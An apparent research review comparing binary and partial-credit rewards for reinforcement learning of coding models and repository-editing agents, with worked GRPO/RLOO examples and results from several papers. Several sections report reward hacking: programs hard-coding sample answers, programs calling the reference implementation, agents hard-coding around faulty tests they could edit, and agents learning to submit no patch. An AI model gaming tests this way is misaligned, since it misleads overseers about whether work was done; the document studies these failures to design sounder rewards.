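A binary reward requires a threshold score that counts as a pass. If the threshold is the best known value, every program that falls short of it gets 0, however close it comes. If the threshold is 90% of that value, a program that reaches it on every test gets full reward, and further improvement earns nothing more. When nobody knows the best possible answer, there is no natural threshold for a full pass. Partial credit based on the score then directly measures what the task asks for, unlike the share of tests passed in an ordinary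 problem.

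## What happens when the test suite is wrong or too weak?

Tests can mislead training even when the checker is perfect. A test may reject a correct program (a false negative) because its stored answer is wrong or its input breaks the problem's rules. The suite may also accept a wrong program (a false positive) because no test exposes the mistake. Partial credit limits the damage from false negatives, but it also gives wrong programs more ways to earn a reward.

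### How a 5% error rate adds up

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models for programming contests on problems, solutions and tests written by other language models. These problems had no official answers, so the researchers ran several candidate solutions on each test input and stored the most common output as the expected answer. They checked this method on 500 existing problems with known answers, using 20 tests and eight DeepSeek-R1 solutions per problem. The most common output was wrong for 5.27% of the tests.

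Suppose each test is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, and a correct program fails every wrong test. The program then passes all $K$ tests with probability $(1-e)^K$, while its expected pass rate is $1-e$ for a suite of any size:

| Tests in the suite | Chance that a correct program passes all | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 94.7% |
| 15 | 44% | 94.7% |
| 40 | 11% | 94.7% |
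| 100 | 0.4% | 94.7% |

With 40 tests, a correct program earns the binary reward only 11% of the time but keeps about 95% of the pass-rate reward. Because all rollouts for a problem are run against the same tests, the 11% is a share of problems. On the other 89%, no correct program can earn the binary reward, however often the model writes one.

In practice the errors are not independent, because one cause often spoils many tests for the same problem. When Wu and colleagues checked 150 of their own problems by hand, 12.7% had wrong stored answers. In 94% of these cases, the problem asked for a function without specifying an input and output format, and its tests ended up with empty answers. A simple filter now removes such problems.

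In another of their measurements, the solutions they selected by voting passed 92.15% of the tests with known answers. If the failures had been independent, only about 20% of the solutions would have passed all 20 of their tests, but 85% did, so the failures were strongly clustered. The measurement covers wrong solutions rather than wrong stored answers, but wrong stored answers probably cluster too, because they come from the same kind of solutions.

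At the other extreme, all the wrong tests could belong to 5.27% of the problems. The binary reward would then reject correct programs only on those problems. Partial credit would not help there, because a correct program would fail all their tests. Partial credit helps most when many problems have one or two bad tests each.

The error rate is uncertain. With four solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the vote was right 94.4% of the time in one of the paper's experiments and 89.9% in another, although both used 500 problems from the same collection. Replacing two of the four solutions with two from a Qwen3 model raised the lower figure to 92.6%, which suggests that solutions from one model tend to share mistakes.

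### When shared errors cancel

Wu and colleagues set the reward to 5 times the pass rate, or -2 if the code was missing or did not compile. They argue that wrong tests do less harm under this reward because all eight rollouts in a group are scored on the same tests. If every program fails one of the $K$ tests that it should have passed, each pass rate and the group's mean fall by the same $1/K$, so no advantage changes.

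They also say that this does not remove errors that affect some solutions more than others. Suppose a suite has 40 tests, one of them with a wrong stored answer. One program in the group makes the same mistake that produced that answer and so passes all 40. A correct program passes 39, and two other wrong programs pass 30 and 20:

| Program | Tests passed | GRPO advantage, binary | GRPO advantage, pass rate |
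|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the mistake in the stored answer | 40 | 1.73 | 0.96 |
| Correct | 39 | -0.58 | 0.84 |
| Wrong | 30 | -0.58 | -0.28 |
| Wrong | 20 | -0.58 | -1.52 |

The program that repeats the mistake gains the most under either reward. The binary reward also makes the correct program less likely, while the pass rate makes it more likely. Without the program that repeats the mistake, the binary reward would give no signal, and the pass rate would rank the correct program first.

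Errors from voting are more likely to cause this situation than random errors are. A wrong answer wins the vote only if several solutions agree on it, so it usually reflects a mistake that models often make. Wu and colleagues' model had also learned from solutions by the two models that supplied the votes, so it may have picked up some of their mistakes.

X-Coder uses partial credit for its denser signal and faster learning, citing earlier work. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the paper's 14-billion-parameter model from 64.2% to 67.5% on version 5 of LiveCodeBench. The paper does not compare partial credit with a binary reward, which might have done as well.

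### A small amount of partial credit

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* does make this comparison, with a reward designed for imperfect tests. A program earns 1.1 for passing every test, -0.1 for passing none, and a tenth of its pass rate otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on about 3,300 problems of medium difficulty, with roughly 40 tests each.

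They used three sets of tests. The first came from *CodeContests+*. For the second, a language model wrote nearly correct programs and then tests to expose their mistakes, and a validator removed inputs that broke the problem's rules. The third was the same, but without the validator.

| Tests used in training | LiveCodeBench, binary | LiveCodeBench, partial credit | Codeforces, binary | Codeforces, partial credit |
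|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CodeContests+* | 65.41 | 66.30 | 35.56 | 37.74 |
| New tests | 67.84 | 68.39 | 38.47 | 38.50 |
| New tests, no validator | 66.02 | 67.21 | 35.91 | 38.15 |

Models trained with partial credit scored higher than those trained with pass/fail rewards in all three comparisons on both benchmarks. With the new tests, partial credit helped more when the validator was not used. The gain on LiveCodeBench was 1.19 points without the validator and 0.55 with it, and the gain on Codeforces was 2.24 without it and 0.03 with it. This pattern would be expected if partial credit helps mainly by reducing the effect of bad tests. However, each LiveCodeBench gain amounts to only a few problems, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

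Improving the tests mattered more than changing the reward. With a binary reward throughout, replacing the *CodeContests+* tests with the new tests raised the LiveCodeBench score by 2.43 points. Leaving out the validator lowered the score by 1.82 points, and partial credit recovered about two-thirds of that loss.

The validator rejected around 30% of the generated tests, but manual inspection found that about 10% of the tests it accepted were still invalid. If these invalid tests were spread randomly across problems and always rejected correct programs, a correct program would pass only 1.5% of suites with 40 tests, and the binary reward could hardly have worked. Yet training with the binary reward gave a score of 67.84. The invalid tests must therefore be concentrated in certain problems, or many of them must be harmless because correct programs still print the stored answer.

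A correct program can fail an invalid test, as in the paper's example. The problem involves a network of points joined by edges, without loops. Given the sum of the distances from each point to all the others, the program has to work out the length of every edge. In a valid test, all lengths are whole numbers of at least 1. In the faulty test, eight points lie in a row, and the first two sums are 32 and 28. Moving from the first point to the second brings seven points closer by the length of the edge and puts one point farther away by the same length. The sums should therefore differ by six times the edge's length, which makes the length 4/6, so no valid network fits these numbers. The stored answer gives the edge a length of 0, and a correct program that rounds differently fails the test.

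This scheme gives very little partial credit. A correct program that fails one test of 40 earns 0.0975, about 9% of the full reward. In the group of four above, its GRPO advantage would be -0.52, only slightly better than the -0.58 it gets under the binary reward. The scheme protects correct programs only when no program in the group passes every test, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards then largely cancels the factor of a tenth.

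Performance was stable with that factor between 0.05 and 0.20 but clearly worse at 0. This fits the idea that the benefit comes mostly from groups with no program that passes every test, where the size of the factor hardly matters as long as it isn't zero.

### A sure 90% or a full solution half the time

With a sound test suite, a wrong program fails at least one test, but it can still earn a high reward if the reward is the pass rate. Suppose a model can approach a problem in two ways. The safe approach always passes 90% of the tests, while the risky one passes all of them half the time and none the other half.

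| Approach | Average pass-rate reward | Average binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 0 |
| Risky | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model that maximises the pass rate would always take the safe approach and never solve the problem. This ranking depends on how many tests the risky approach passes when it fails. If its failed attempts pass a share $f$ of the tests, its average pass rate is $0.5+0.5f$, which exceeds the safe approach's 0.9 only when $f$ is above 0.8.

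The same preference appears within a single GRPO group. A group might contain two safe programs and two risky ones, with one of the risky programs succeeding. The safe programs each have a pass rate of 0.9 and an advantage of 0.49. The successful risky program has a pass rate of 1 and an advantage of 0.74, while the failed one has a pass rate of 0 and an advantage of -1.72. Although the successful program has the highest advantage, the two risky programs average -0.49, so the update favours the safe approach. The binary reward favours the risky approach instead, with average advantages of 0.58 for the risky programs and -0.58 for the safe ones.

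This example treats the success rate of the risky approach as fixed. If the model can learn what distinguishes its successes from its failures, either reward will also teach it to succeed more often. Once the risky approach works more than 90% of the time, its average pass rate is higher too. But the model may abandon the approach before then.

### Why DeepCoder refused partial credit

Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a binary reward to train DeepCoder-14B-Preview because they were concerned about rewarding wrong programs. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 problems in a joint project of the research group Agentica and the company Together AI. A program earned 1 if it passed every sampled test and 0 otherwise. For problems with many tests, the sample was the 15 hardest. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, the trainer judged a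 test's difficulty by the length of its input and allowed programs 6 to 12 seconds.

According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this rule keeps the model from learning to print memorised answers to public tests or to handle simple edge cases without solving the main problem. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* adds that partial rewards could lead to reward hacking, which is earning reward without doing the intended task. If 3 of the 15 tests are examples from the problem statement, a program that only prints those three answers has a pass rate of 0.2 but a binary reward of 0.

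A binary reward needs accurate tests. In early experiments by Luo and colleagues, problems with flawed or missing tests often gave no reward or a misleading one, which made training unstable. The team then kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint* reports that each problem also needed at least five tests.

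Using only 15 tests leaves fewer chances for a bad one to reject a correct program. By the earlier calculation, a correct program has a 44% chance of passing all 15, compared with 11% for 40 tests. Long inputs also expose slow programs, including the brute-force ones that can earn a high pass rate. But the longest inputs aren't always the best at exposing other errors. In the largest-sum example, program B fails only on lists of all negative numbers. If those lists are short, the 15 longest tests will not include them, and B will earn the full binary reward. A reward based on the pass rate over the whole suite would have given B less than a correct program.

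DeepCoder scored 60.6% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 53.0% for the model it started from. This shows that a binary reward can work well with carefully filtered tests. There was no comparison run using partial credit, so we can't tell whether partial credit would have caused the problems the team wanted to avoid.

### Hard-coded answers

Wu and colleagues looked for such problems in a model trained on pass rates. They inspected 700 rollouts by hand, four for each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems. Sixty of them (8.6%) contained a suspicious shortcut. In 56 of these, the program included the sample inputs and answers from the problem statement, and in the other four it printed a constant or some other trivial guess.

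Of the 60 programs that used these shortcuts, 59 failed all the hidden tests. The other also contained a correct general method, so it didn't need the stored samples. Hard-coding therefore did not inflate the benchmark score. It did take up about one answer in twelve, although the model might not have solved those problems without hard-coding either.

The audit doesn't show that the pass-rate reward caused the hard-coding, because the researchers did not inspect the model before reinforcement learning or train a second one with a binary reward. They also report that 566 of 700 rollouts (81%) passed, which is puzzling because their best model scored 63.4% on the same edition of the benchmark.

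Still, the way GRPO works makes a causal link plausible. Suppose two of a problem's 40 training tests are samples from its statement. In a group of eight programs, one prints the stored answers to those two tests, and the other seven pass no tests. The first program's pass rate is only 0.05, but GRPO reinforces it as strongly as it would the only correct program in a group. With a binary reward, all eight would score zero, and the group would provide no signal.

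A program can also exploit a binary reward by cheating its way past the whole suite. *Kevin* (2025), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, reports this on tasks that were too hard for the model. Some programs called the reference implementation instead of replacing it. These were likely to be the only programs in their group with a positive reward, so dividing by the group's standard deviation reinforced them disproportionately. The researchers switched to a stronger starting model, and later added stricter checks because that model also found shortcuts.

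Models may also hard-code more often when tests reject valid answers. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and let them read and edit most of the tests. Nine problems had faulty tests, mostly because the grader accepted only one of many valid outputs. In one problem, the first part of the answer could be any positive whole number, but the test accepted only 20250126.

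| Agent | Hard-coded answers, 145 sound problems | Hard-coded answers, 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22.2% |

The last column represents only four, three and two problems, but the difference is large for every agent. Gabor and colleagues did not train the agents, so these results show how finished models respond to faulty tests, not what models learn from training on them. In ordinary contest training, the model also cannot read the hidden tests. If a model can read them, faulty tests make hard-coding one of the few ways to earn a full reward, and a binary reward then reinforces it.

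### Weak suites under a binary reward

A requirement to pass every test is only as strict as the tests. In their paper on *Themis*, a system for generating tests, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted the tests in a version of TACO, the dataset that Wang and colleagues used for VeRPO. About 40% of its problems had five tests or fewer, and 27% had only one. When a problem has only one test, the pass rate and the binary reward are identical, so the choice between them makes no difference on those problems.

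Ye, Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on several versions of KodCode, a collection of problems and tests generated by language models. Their setup largely follows DeepCoder's, so the reward was presumably binary.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.9% |
| 10,000 random KodCode problems | 16.4% |
| 10,000 KodCode problems, without those that were easy or had too few tests | 17.5% |
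| The filtered selection, with new tests from Themis | 19.4% |

On the random problems, the average reward rose quickly towards 1 and the model learned almost nothing. The researchers attribute this to wrong programs that passed the weak tests. When nearly every program passes, most groups provide no learning signal. With four rollouts per problem, as in these runs, 66% of groups provide none if the pass probability is 90%. Weak tests can therefore waste as many rollouts as problems that are far too hard do.

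Some of those high rewards may have been deserved, since Luo and colleagues found KodCode too easy for their larger model. The last two rows give a fairer comparison of the test suites because both exclude the easiest problems. In those rows, the new tests raised the score by 1.9 points. On TACO, replacing the original tests raised the LiveCodeBench scores of all four models in the study by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

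Themis has a language model write one program that generates test inputs and another that checks them against the problem's rules, then runs a reference solution to get the expected outputs. It also has models of different sizes write wrong solutions, then chooses a small set of tests that exposes as many mistakes in those solutions as possible. It keeps the longest and shortest inputs too, so a short list of negative numbers is more likely to remain than under DeepCoder's rule. With DeepSeek-R1 writing the generators, the full suites caught 95.6% of the wrong solutions, compared with 89.3% for TACO's own tests. The reduced suites, about a fifth of the size of the full ones, caught 94.7%.

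Even a few missed errors matter on hard problems. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the suite accepts a share $a$ of wrong programs, the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

$$\frac{a(1-p)}{p+a(1-p)}$$

Suppose the model succeeds 5% of the time. With TACO's tests ($a = 0.107$), two-thirds of the accepted programs are wrong. With the reduced Themis suites ($a = 0.053$), half are wrong. If the model succeeds 50% of the time, those shares fall to about 10% and 5%. These figures assume that the suites catch the model's own mistakes as often as they caught the artificial ones.

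A wrong program that passes every test earns 1 under both pass/fail and partial-credit rewards, so switching between them doesn't help. Some developers therefore inspect programs after they pass. For a model that edits existing projects, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a second model that looks for reward hacking in passing submissions and sets the reward to 0 when it finds any. Other judges examine groups of attempts with no successes to determine whether the task is hard or the grading is faulty. Together, these checks address both wrong programs that pass and correct programs that fail, but they take more computation than running the tests and depend on the judges' accuracy.

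### Do models settle for partly correct programs?

Judging by the example of the safe and risky approaches, a model trained on pass rates may learn to write programs that pass most tests instead of trying methods that could pass them all. None of these studies measures whether this happens. Researchers could test it directly by training the same model separately with each reward and comparing the programs written for problems that remain unsolved. If the prediction is right, the model trained on pass rates would more often write programs that pass many of the tests, and would try fewer methods that could pass all of them.

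Li and colleagues have much of the data for such a test. They warn that pass-rate rewards can reinforce programs that overfit the suite, but they compare the trained models only by how often a program passes every test. They report the share of partial-pass programs during training only for the pass-rate run, so it can't be compared with the binary run. In three of their four settings, the two rewards ended with almost the same pass@1, so settling is unlikely to have greatly reduced the number of problems those models solved. The pass-rate models' lower pass@16 scores are consistent with mild settling, since a model that keeps to safe methods would solve fewer different problems.

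Wu and colleagues' error counts show no clear sign of settling either. On 268 LiveCodeBench problems, their model averaged 69.6 wrong answers before reinforcement learning and 67.9 after it. The number of answers that ran out of space before producing a complete program fell from 21.9 to 11.8. But these counts do not distinguish wrong answers that pass nearly all the tests from those that pass none.

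Wu and colleagues report that, late in reinforcement learning, their model occasionally exploited edge cases to earn partial rewards. Their evidence is the audit described above, in which all but one of the shortcut programs failed every hidden test and so would have earned no partial credit from those tests. Such shortcuts would earn more partial credit on some problems than on others. A program that always prints 0 passes only the tests whose answer is 0, usually a small share. On a problem with yes-or-no answers, however, a program that always prints "no" could pass half the suite.

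## Does the answer change for agents that edit whole repositories?

A program that always prints "no" might pass half the tests for a contest problem. An agent working on an existing software project can get a much higher pass rate without writing any code, because most of the project's tests pass before it starts.

### Two kinds of tests

The agent starts with a snapshot of a project's repository and a request to fix a bug or add a feature. It searches and edits files and runs commands, often for about a hundred steps, then submits its changes as a patch.

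Two kinds of hidden tests determine whether the patch is correct. Fail-to-pass tests check the requested change, so they fail on the original code and should pass with the patch applied. Pass-to-pass tests check what the project could already do. If one fails after the patch, the patch has broken something (a regression). The binary reward usually requires all of these tests to pass.

Suppose a suite has 2 fail-to-pass tests and 98 pass-to-pass tests. An agent that changes nothing passes 98 of the 100, so its pass-rate reward is 0.98. Suppose two rollouts in a group of four do this and the other two attempt the task:

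| Patch | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Pass-to-pass tests passed | Binary reward | Pass-rate reward | RLOO advantage, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (two rollouts) | 0 of 2 | 98 of 98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Half the change, nothing broken | 1 of 2 | 98 of 98 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| The whole change, ten tests broken | 2 of 2 | 88 of 98 | 0 | 0.90 | -0.08 |

Training with the pass-rate reward makes the agent more likely to submit no patch. A perfect patch would earn only 0.02 more than no patch, while a careless edit that stops the project from loading could earn 0.98 less.

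### The collapse of pass-rate training

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on 4,455 repair tasks in Python projects from R2E-Gym. Each training step used 64 tasks with eight rollouts per task. They decided in advance to stop any run whose validation score stayed below its starting level for 30 steps.

The run with the plain pass rate ended this way at about step 50. So did a run with fixed difficulty weights like those Li and colleagues tried on contest problems. Fixed weights can't correct much of the imbalance. Even if both fail-to-pass tests in the example had the top weight of 3 and all the others a weight of 1, an unchanged project would still score 98/104, or 0.94.

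To measure the imbalance, Xu and colleagues took patches from a run with their own method, CodeLift, and scored them by pass rate. They counted a test that runs on many inputs as one family of tests. The average penalty for patches that broke more families than they fixed was 3.71 times the average reward for patches that fixed more than they broke. With CodeLift's scoring, the ratio was 1.08. The researchers conclude that training on pass rate made the model too cautious, because the possible gain from a change was not worth the risk.

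Two of their other runs did not collapse, which supports this explanation. One used the harmonic mean of the two pass rates, $2fp/(f+p)$, where $f$ is the share of fail-to-pass tests passed and $p$ is the share of pass-to-pass tests passed. This reward is 0 for an unchanged project. The other used weights adapted from VeRPO, which give little credit for tests that nearly every patch passes.

Most of the positive advantages in the pass-rate run went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged, but this finding is weaker support because it comes from steps 49 to 51, when the run had already failed. The caution could be a result of the collapse as well as its cause. Training on repositories can also fail without partial credit. *What Broke & Why* describes an unsuccessful attempt to train an agent on about 280 SWE-bench tasks with a binary reward.

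### How CodeLift weights tests

The number of tests for a function often has little to do with its importance. CodeLift tries to correct for this by using the results of the rollout group. After running all the final patches on all the tests, the trainer:

1. merges tests that exactly the same patches pass;
2. merges patches that pass exactly the same tests;
3. gives each group of tests a weight according to how many groups of patches fail it.

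If $d_g$ is the share of patch groups that fail test group $g$, the weight is

$$w_g=\frac{d_g}{\sum_h d_h}$$

where the sum runs over all the test groups. A patch's reward is the total weight of the test groups it passes. Merging the patches keeps a common failure from counting many times. If six of eight agents change nothing, for example, they count as one patch group.

The paper works through an example with five patches and six tests. P1 and P4 pass the same tests, so there are four patch groups:

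| Patches that pass | Number of tests | Patch groups that fail | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P4 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.3 |
| P5 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.3 |
| P2 and P5 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.2 |
| P3 and P5 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.2 |
| All five | 2, merged | 0 of 4 | 0 |

P1 and P4 earn 0.3, P2 and P3 earn 0.2, and P5 earns 0.7. The first four rewards average 0.25, so P5's RLOO advantage is 0.45. The plain pass rate would give P1 through P4 the same reward, since each passes three of the six tests.

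A task from pandas, a Python library for data analysis, shows the effect of merging tests. The agent had to make three internal classes show a warning when used, remove those classes from a list of public names, and keep an existing function working. Three tests checked the warnings, one test checked each of the other two requirements, and four more tests passed on every patch. One patch added the warnings but failed the other two requirements, so it passed 7 of the 9 tests. Another met those two requirements but added no warnings, so it passed 6. CodeLift ranked the second patch higher, giving it 0.625 and the first 0.375.

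With only eight rollouts, though, unrelated tests can have the same results by chance. Tests that no patch passes all end up in one group, even if they check different things. If a missing import in one patch makes 60 unrelated tests fail, and every other patch passes them, those 60 tests also end up in one group.

### Scoring unfinished work

A long rollout can contain a good repair that the agent later spoils. CodeLift therefore also scores intermediate states of the repository. Whenever the agent runs tests of its own, the trainer saves the state of the project and later runs the hidden tests on it. The agent's own test results do not affect the reward. If the hidden test results have changed since the last saved state, the steps in between get a separate advantage:

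$$A_i=S(s_i)-b$$

Here $S(s_i)$ is the score of saved state $s_i$ under the weights above, and $b$ is the average final score of the other rollouts. If only some of the tests in a merged group pass in an intermediate state, the state earns that fraction of the group's weight.

In the five-patch example, the rollout that produced P5 had two intermediate states:

| State | Score | Advantage of the steps leading to it |
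|---|---|---|
| First saved state | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second saved state | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Final patch | 0.7 | 0.45 |

Between the second saved state and the final patch, the agent must have broken a test worth 0.3 and fixed one worth 0.2, since no other combination of weights gives these scores. The earlier steps keep their higher advantage despite the later mistake.

In a task from NumPy, a numerical computing library, an agent's first repair passed all eight tests, but a later rewrite broke five of them. If only the final patch had been scored, every step would have had an advantage of -0.52. Scoring the intermediate state gave the first repair an advantage of 0.14 and still penalized the rewrite.

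The method can also penalise useful work. In a task from the web library aiohttp, an agent added the right check but forgot an import, then added the import and passed every test. The steps that added the check got an advantage of -0.86, although the final patch kept the check.

### CodeLift's results

Xu and colleagues tested the models on SWE-bench Verified and on the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which more often require changes to several files. The models made eight attempts at each task:

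| Training reward | Verified, pass@1 | Verified, pass@8 | Pro, pass@1 | Pro, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.00% | 50.60% | 12.17% | 35.71% |
| Binary | 34.63% | 56.80% | 16.54% | 41.73% |
| Harmonic mean | 34.45% | 58.00% | 16.92% | 38.72% |
| VeRPO weights | 34.45% | 55.40% | 19.50% | 42.86% |
| Harmonic mean with intermediate states | 35.55% | 58.40% | 19.36% | 42.48% |
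| CodeLift | 38.30% | 62.80% | 20.16% | 43.23% |

The harmonic mean and VeRPO's weights both stopped the collapse, but on Verified they still ended slightly behind the binary reward at pass@1. CodeLift beat the binary reward by 3.67 points at pass@1 and by 6 points at pass@8. In Li and colleagues' contest experiments, by contrast, the pass-rate models solved fewer distinct problems across repeated attempts than the binary models did. On Pro, CodeLift's lead over VeRPO's weights was small, and at pass@8 it was one task.

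The 95% confidence interval for the 3.67-point lead runs from 2.10 to 5.28 points. It accounts for variation between tasks but not between training runs, because the researchers trained this model once with each reward, using the same random seed. After step 180, the binary model's monitoring score on Verified varied between 30.4% and 35.0%, while CodeLift's stayed between 35.8% and 36.2%. The size of the lead therefore depends on when training stops, although the researchers chose step 200 in advance.

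It is also unclear which part of the method helps most. With the test weights but without intermediate scoring, pass@1 was 35.83% on Verified and 19.88% on Pro. Adding intermediate scoring raised pass@1 by 2.47 points on Verified but only 0.28 on Pro. Adding it to the harmonic-mean reward instead helped more on Pro, with a gain of 2.44 points compared with 1.10 on Verified.

The 2.47-point effect on Verified is surprisingly large given how rarely intermediate scoring seems to have changed anything. The paper's analysis of 210 training steps includes 1,047 intermediate stretches with their own advantage. At 512 rollouts per step, at most about 1% of the roughly 107,500 rollouts had such a stretch. Chance differences between single runs may account for part of the effect.

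Results with a second model support the overall finding. The researchers trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct on 1,100 tasks from another collection, SWE-rebench, using both RLOO and GRPO. On Verified, CodeLift's pass@4 was higher than the binary reward's by 2.20 points with RLOO and 4.44 points with GRPO. On Pro, binary training barely changed pass@1 (34.59% before training, and 34.30% and 34.77% after), while CodeLift raised it to 35.95% and 35.76%. The researchers did not train this model with the plain pass rate, so the evidence for the collapse comes from one model.

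### Should a regression cancel all credit?

Rewards that correct for the large number of pass-to-pass tests can make a regression too cheap. Here are the four rollouts from the first example again, scored in four ways:

| Patch | Pass rate | Harmonic mean | CodeLift | Share of fail-to-pass tests, 0 after any regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (two rollouts) | 0.98 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half the change, nothing broken | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
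| The whole change, ten tests broken | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0 |

The harmonic mean and CodeLift both rank the patch that broke ten tests highest. That may be reasonable if one small repair would fix all ten, but the test results alone don't show whether it would.

The last column follows the rule in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*:

$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{all pass-to-pass tests pass}]\cdot\frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{j=1}^{N_F}F_j$$

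The first factor is 1 if the patch breaks nothing and 0 otherwise, $N_F$ is the number of fail-to-pass tests, and $F_j$ is the result of test $j$. The agent therefore can't get a reward for adding new functions if it breaks old ones. It also gets no reward for doing nothing, which removes the incentive behind the collapse.

This rule suits a model that already tends to leave existing functions intact. The study trained the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.7 Code. Before training, the model failed 83 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark in which agents add features to existing projects. It broke nothing in 84% of those failures, and the median failed attempt passed 86% of the fail-to-pass tests. The rule would give much less partial credit to a weaker model that often breaks things.

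The share of tests passed can still differ from the share of requirements met. In one task with 20 requirements, the model put two functions in the wrong place, and this one mistake made 16 of 137 tests fail.

After training, the model's score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE. The study had no run with a binary reward, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from partial credit.

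Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, chose a milder penalty. They keep the binary reward for the final patch and add credit for individual steps. A second copy of the project repeats the agent's edits and runs the tests after each one, which gives a measure of progress:

$$\Phi=p-0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[b>0]-0.5\,b$$

In this formula, $p$ is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass and $b$ is the share of pass-to-pass tests that now fail. Each step earns credit in proportion to the change in $\Phi$, plus a smaller credit for finding the relevant files. Breaking a test and then repairing it earns no net credit, because the loss on the first step cancels the gain on the second. In the example, $\Phi$ is 0 for the unchanged project, 0.5 for the half-finished change, and about 0.85 for the whole change with ten broken tests.

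Cui and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model solved 63.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 39.3% of SWE-bench Pro when trained with step credit, compared with 59.4% and 34.7% without it. They evaluated checkpoints every five training steps and reported the best, which tends to inflate all these scores. Performance fell when they made the step credit too large. In their design, intermediate test results help decide which steps deserve credit, but the outcome reward for a failed patch stays at 0.

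### Partial credit without running code

Running tests requires a working copy of each project with all its dependencies, which is hard to build for old code. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing the model's patch with the one the developers accepted. The reward is -1 if the answer has the wrong format. Otherwise, it is the textual similarity of the two patches, from 0 to 1. The model receives the relevant files and writes its edits in one answer, so training needs neither tests nor a sandbox. This let the researchers draw on a collection of about 11 million accepted changes from GitHub.

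The similarity score comes from a standard Python tool. If the two texts have $T$ characters in total and the tool finds $M$ matching characters, the score is $2M/T$.

Program B from the largest-sum problem wrongly starts its record at zero. Suppose the developers fixed it by writing `best = min(nums)`. Writing `best = nums[0]` works just as well, but its similarity to the developers' line is only 0.73. Writing `best = len(nums)` is wrong, because it starts the record at the length of the list, yet its similarity is 0.88. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the model from exploring different solutions that work equally well.

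They also trained a version with a discrete reward, which gave 1 for an exact match with the developers' patch and 0 for any other answer in the right format. Both versions learned the format about equally well, but the continuous reward produced better repairs. The average discrete reward was still about zero at the end of training, because developers' patches are too varied for a model to reproduce exactly.

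This result is relevant to the choice between binary and partial rewards only for tasks that the model almost never solves. An exact match is much harder than a patch that passes all the tests, since many different patches can pass. The discrete reward left nearly every group without a signal about the quality of its repairs, much like the binary reward in Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria experiment.

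The 70-billion-parameter model trained with the continuous reward repaired 34.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in one attempt when given the faulty files. The starting model repaired 5.4%, but only 12.2% of its answers had the right format, so learning the format probably explains part of the gain. Supervised training, which also taught the format, reached 29.6%. The paper's headline score of 41.0% came from writing 500 patches per task and using tests to choose among them.

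Later work replaced textual similarity with a model's judgement. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a language model to compare the meaning of the two patches and found that its scores worked better than textual similarity, which was unreliable below 0.5. *SWE-RM* (2025) trained a separate model to score an agent's work without running any code. Using that model's scores as the reward gave a pass@1 about 3 points higher than using feedback from running tests. A graded reward can therefore compete with a test suite in repositories, though the reward model takes extra computation and can make mistakes.

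### What recent coding agents use

Most of the 2026 recipes that state their reward use pass/fail scoring for changes to repositories. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) says the pass/fail result is widely regarded as the most reliable reward for such tasks, but warns that tests can misjudge patches and that agents can exploit the tests. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Rufus-Air* (2026) use the test result alone as the reward. In *Rufus-Air*, a training stage on about 4,000 software and terminal tasks raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 65.60% to 67.80%.

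Other papers adjust the binary reward based on how the agent behaves. *SWE-Master* (2026) makes agents submit when they run out of steps or space, and changes the reward according to how the rollout ended. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) adds small penalties for overlong responses and failed tool calls. These adjustments can give different rewards to two failed rollouts, but they give no credit for passing some of the tests.

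A binary reward gives no signal on many repository tasks at first. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, had a model attempt each task eight times before training. It failed all eight attempts on 3,157 of the 4,772 repair tasks in their first collection (66%) and on 2,566 of the 3,104 tasks that asked for new features (83%). They kept the binary reward and changed how often each task came up. Tasks with no success so far got 20% of the attempts, and the trainer set a task aside for a while after repeated failures. Another 60% went to tasks that the model had solved at least once, with a preference for those it solved about a quarter of the time.

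With this method, Qwen3.8-27B improved from 70.2% to 79.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 9% to 12% on FeatureBench, a benchmark of larger features. Training also covered terminal and office tasks, so the gains don't come from repository tasks alone. Zhang and colleagues did use partial credit for the office tasks, giving attempts below the success threshold their actual score.

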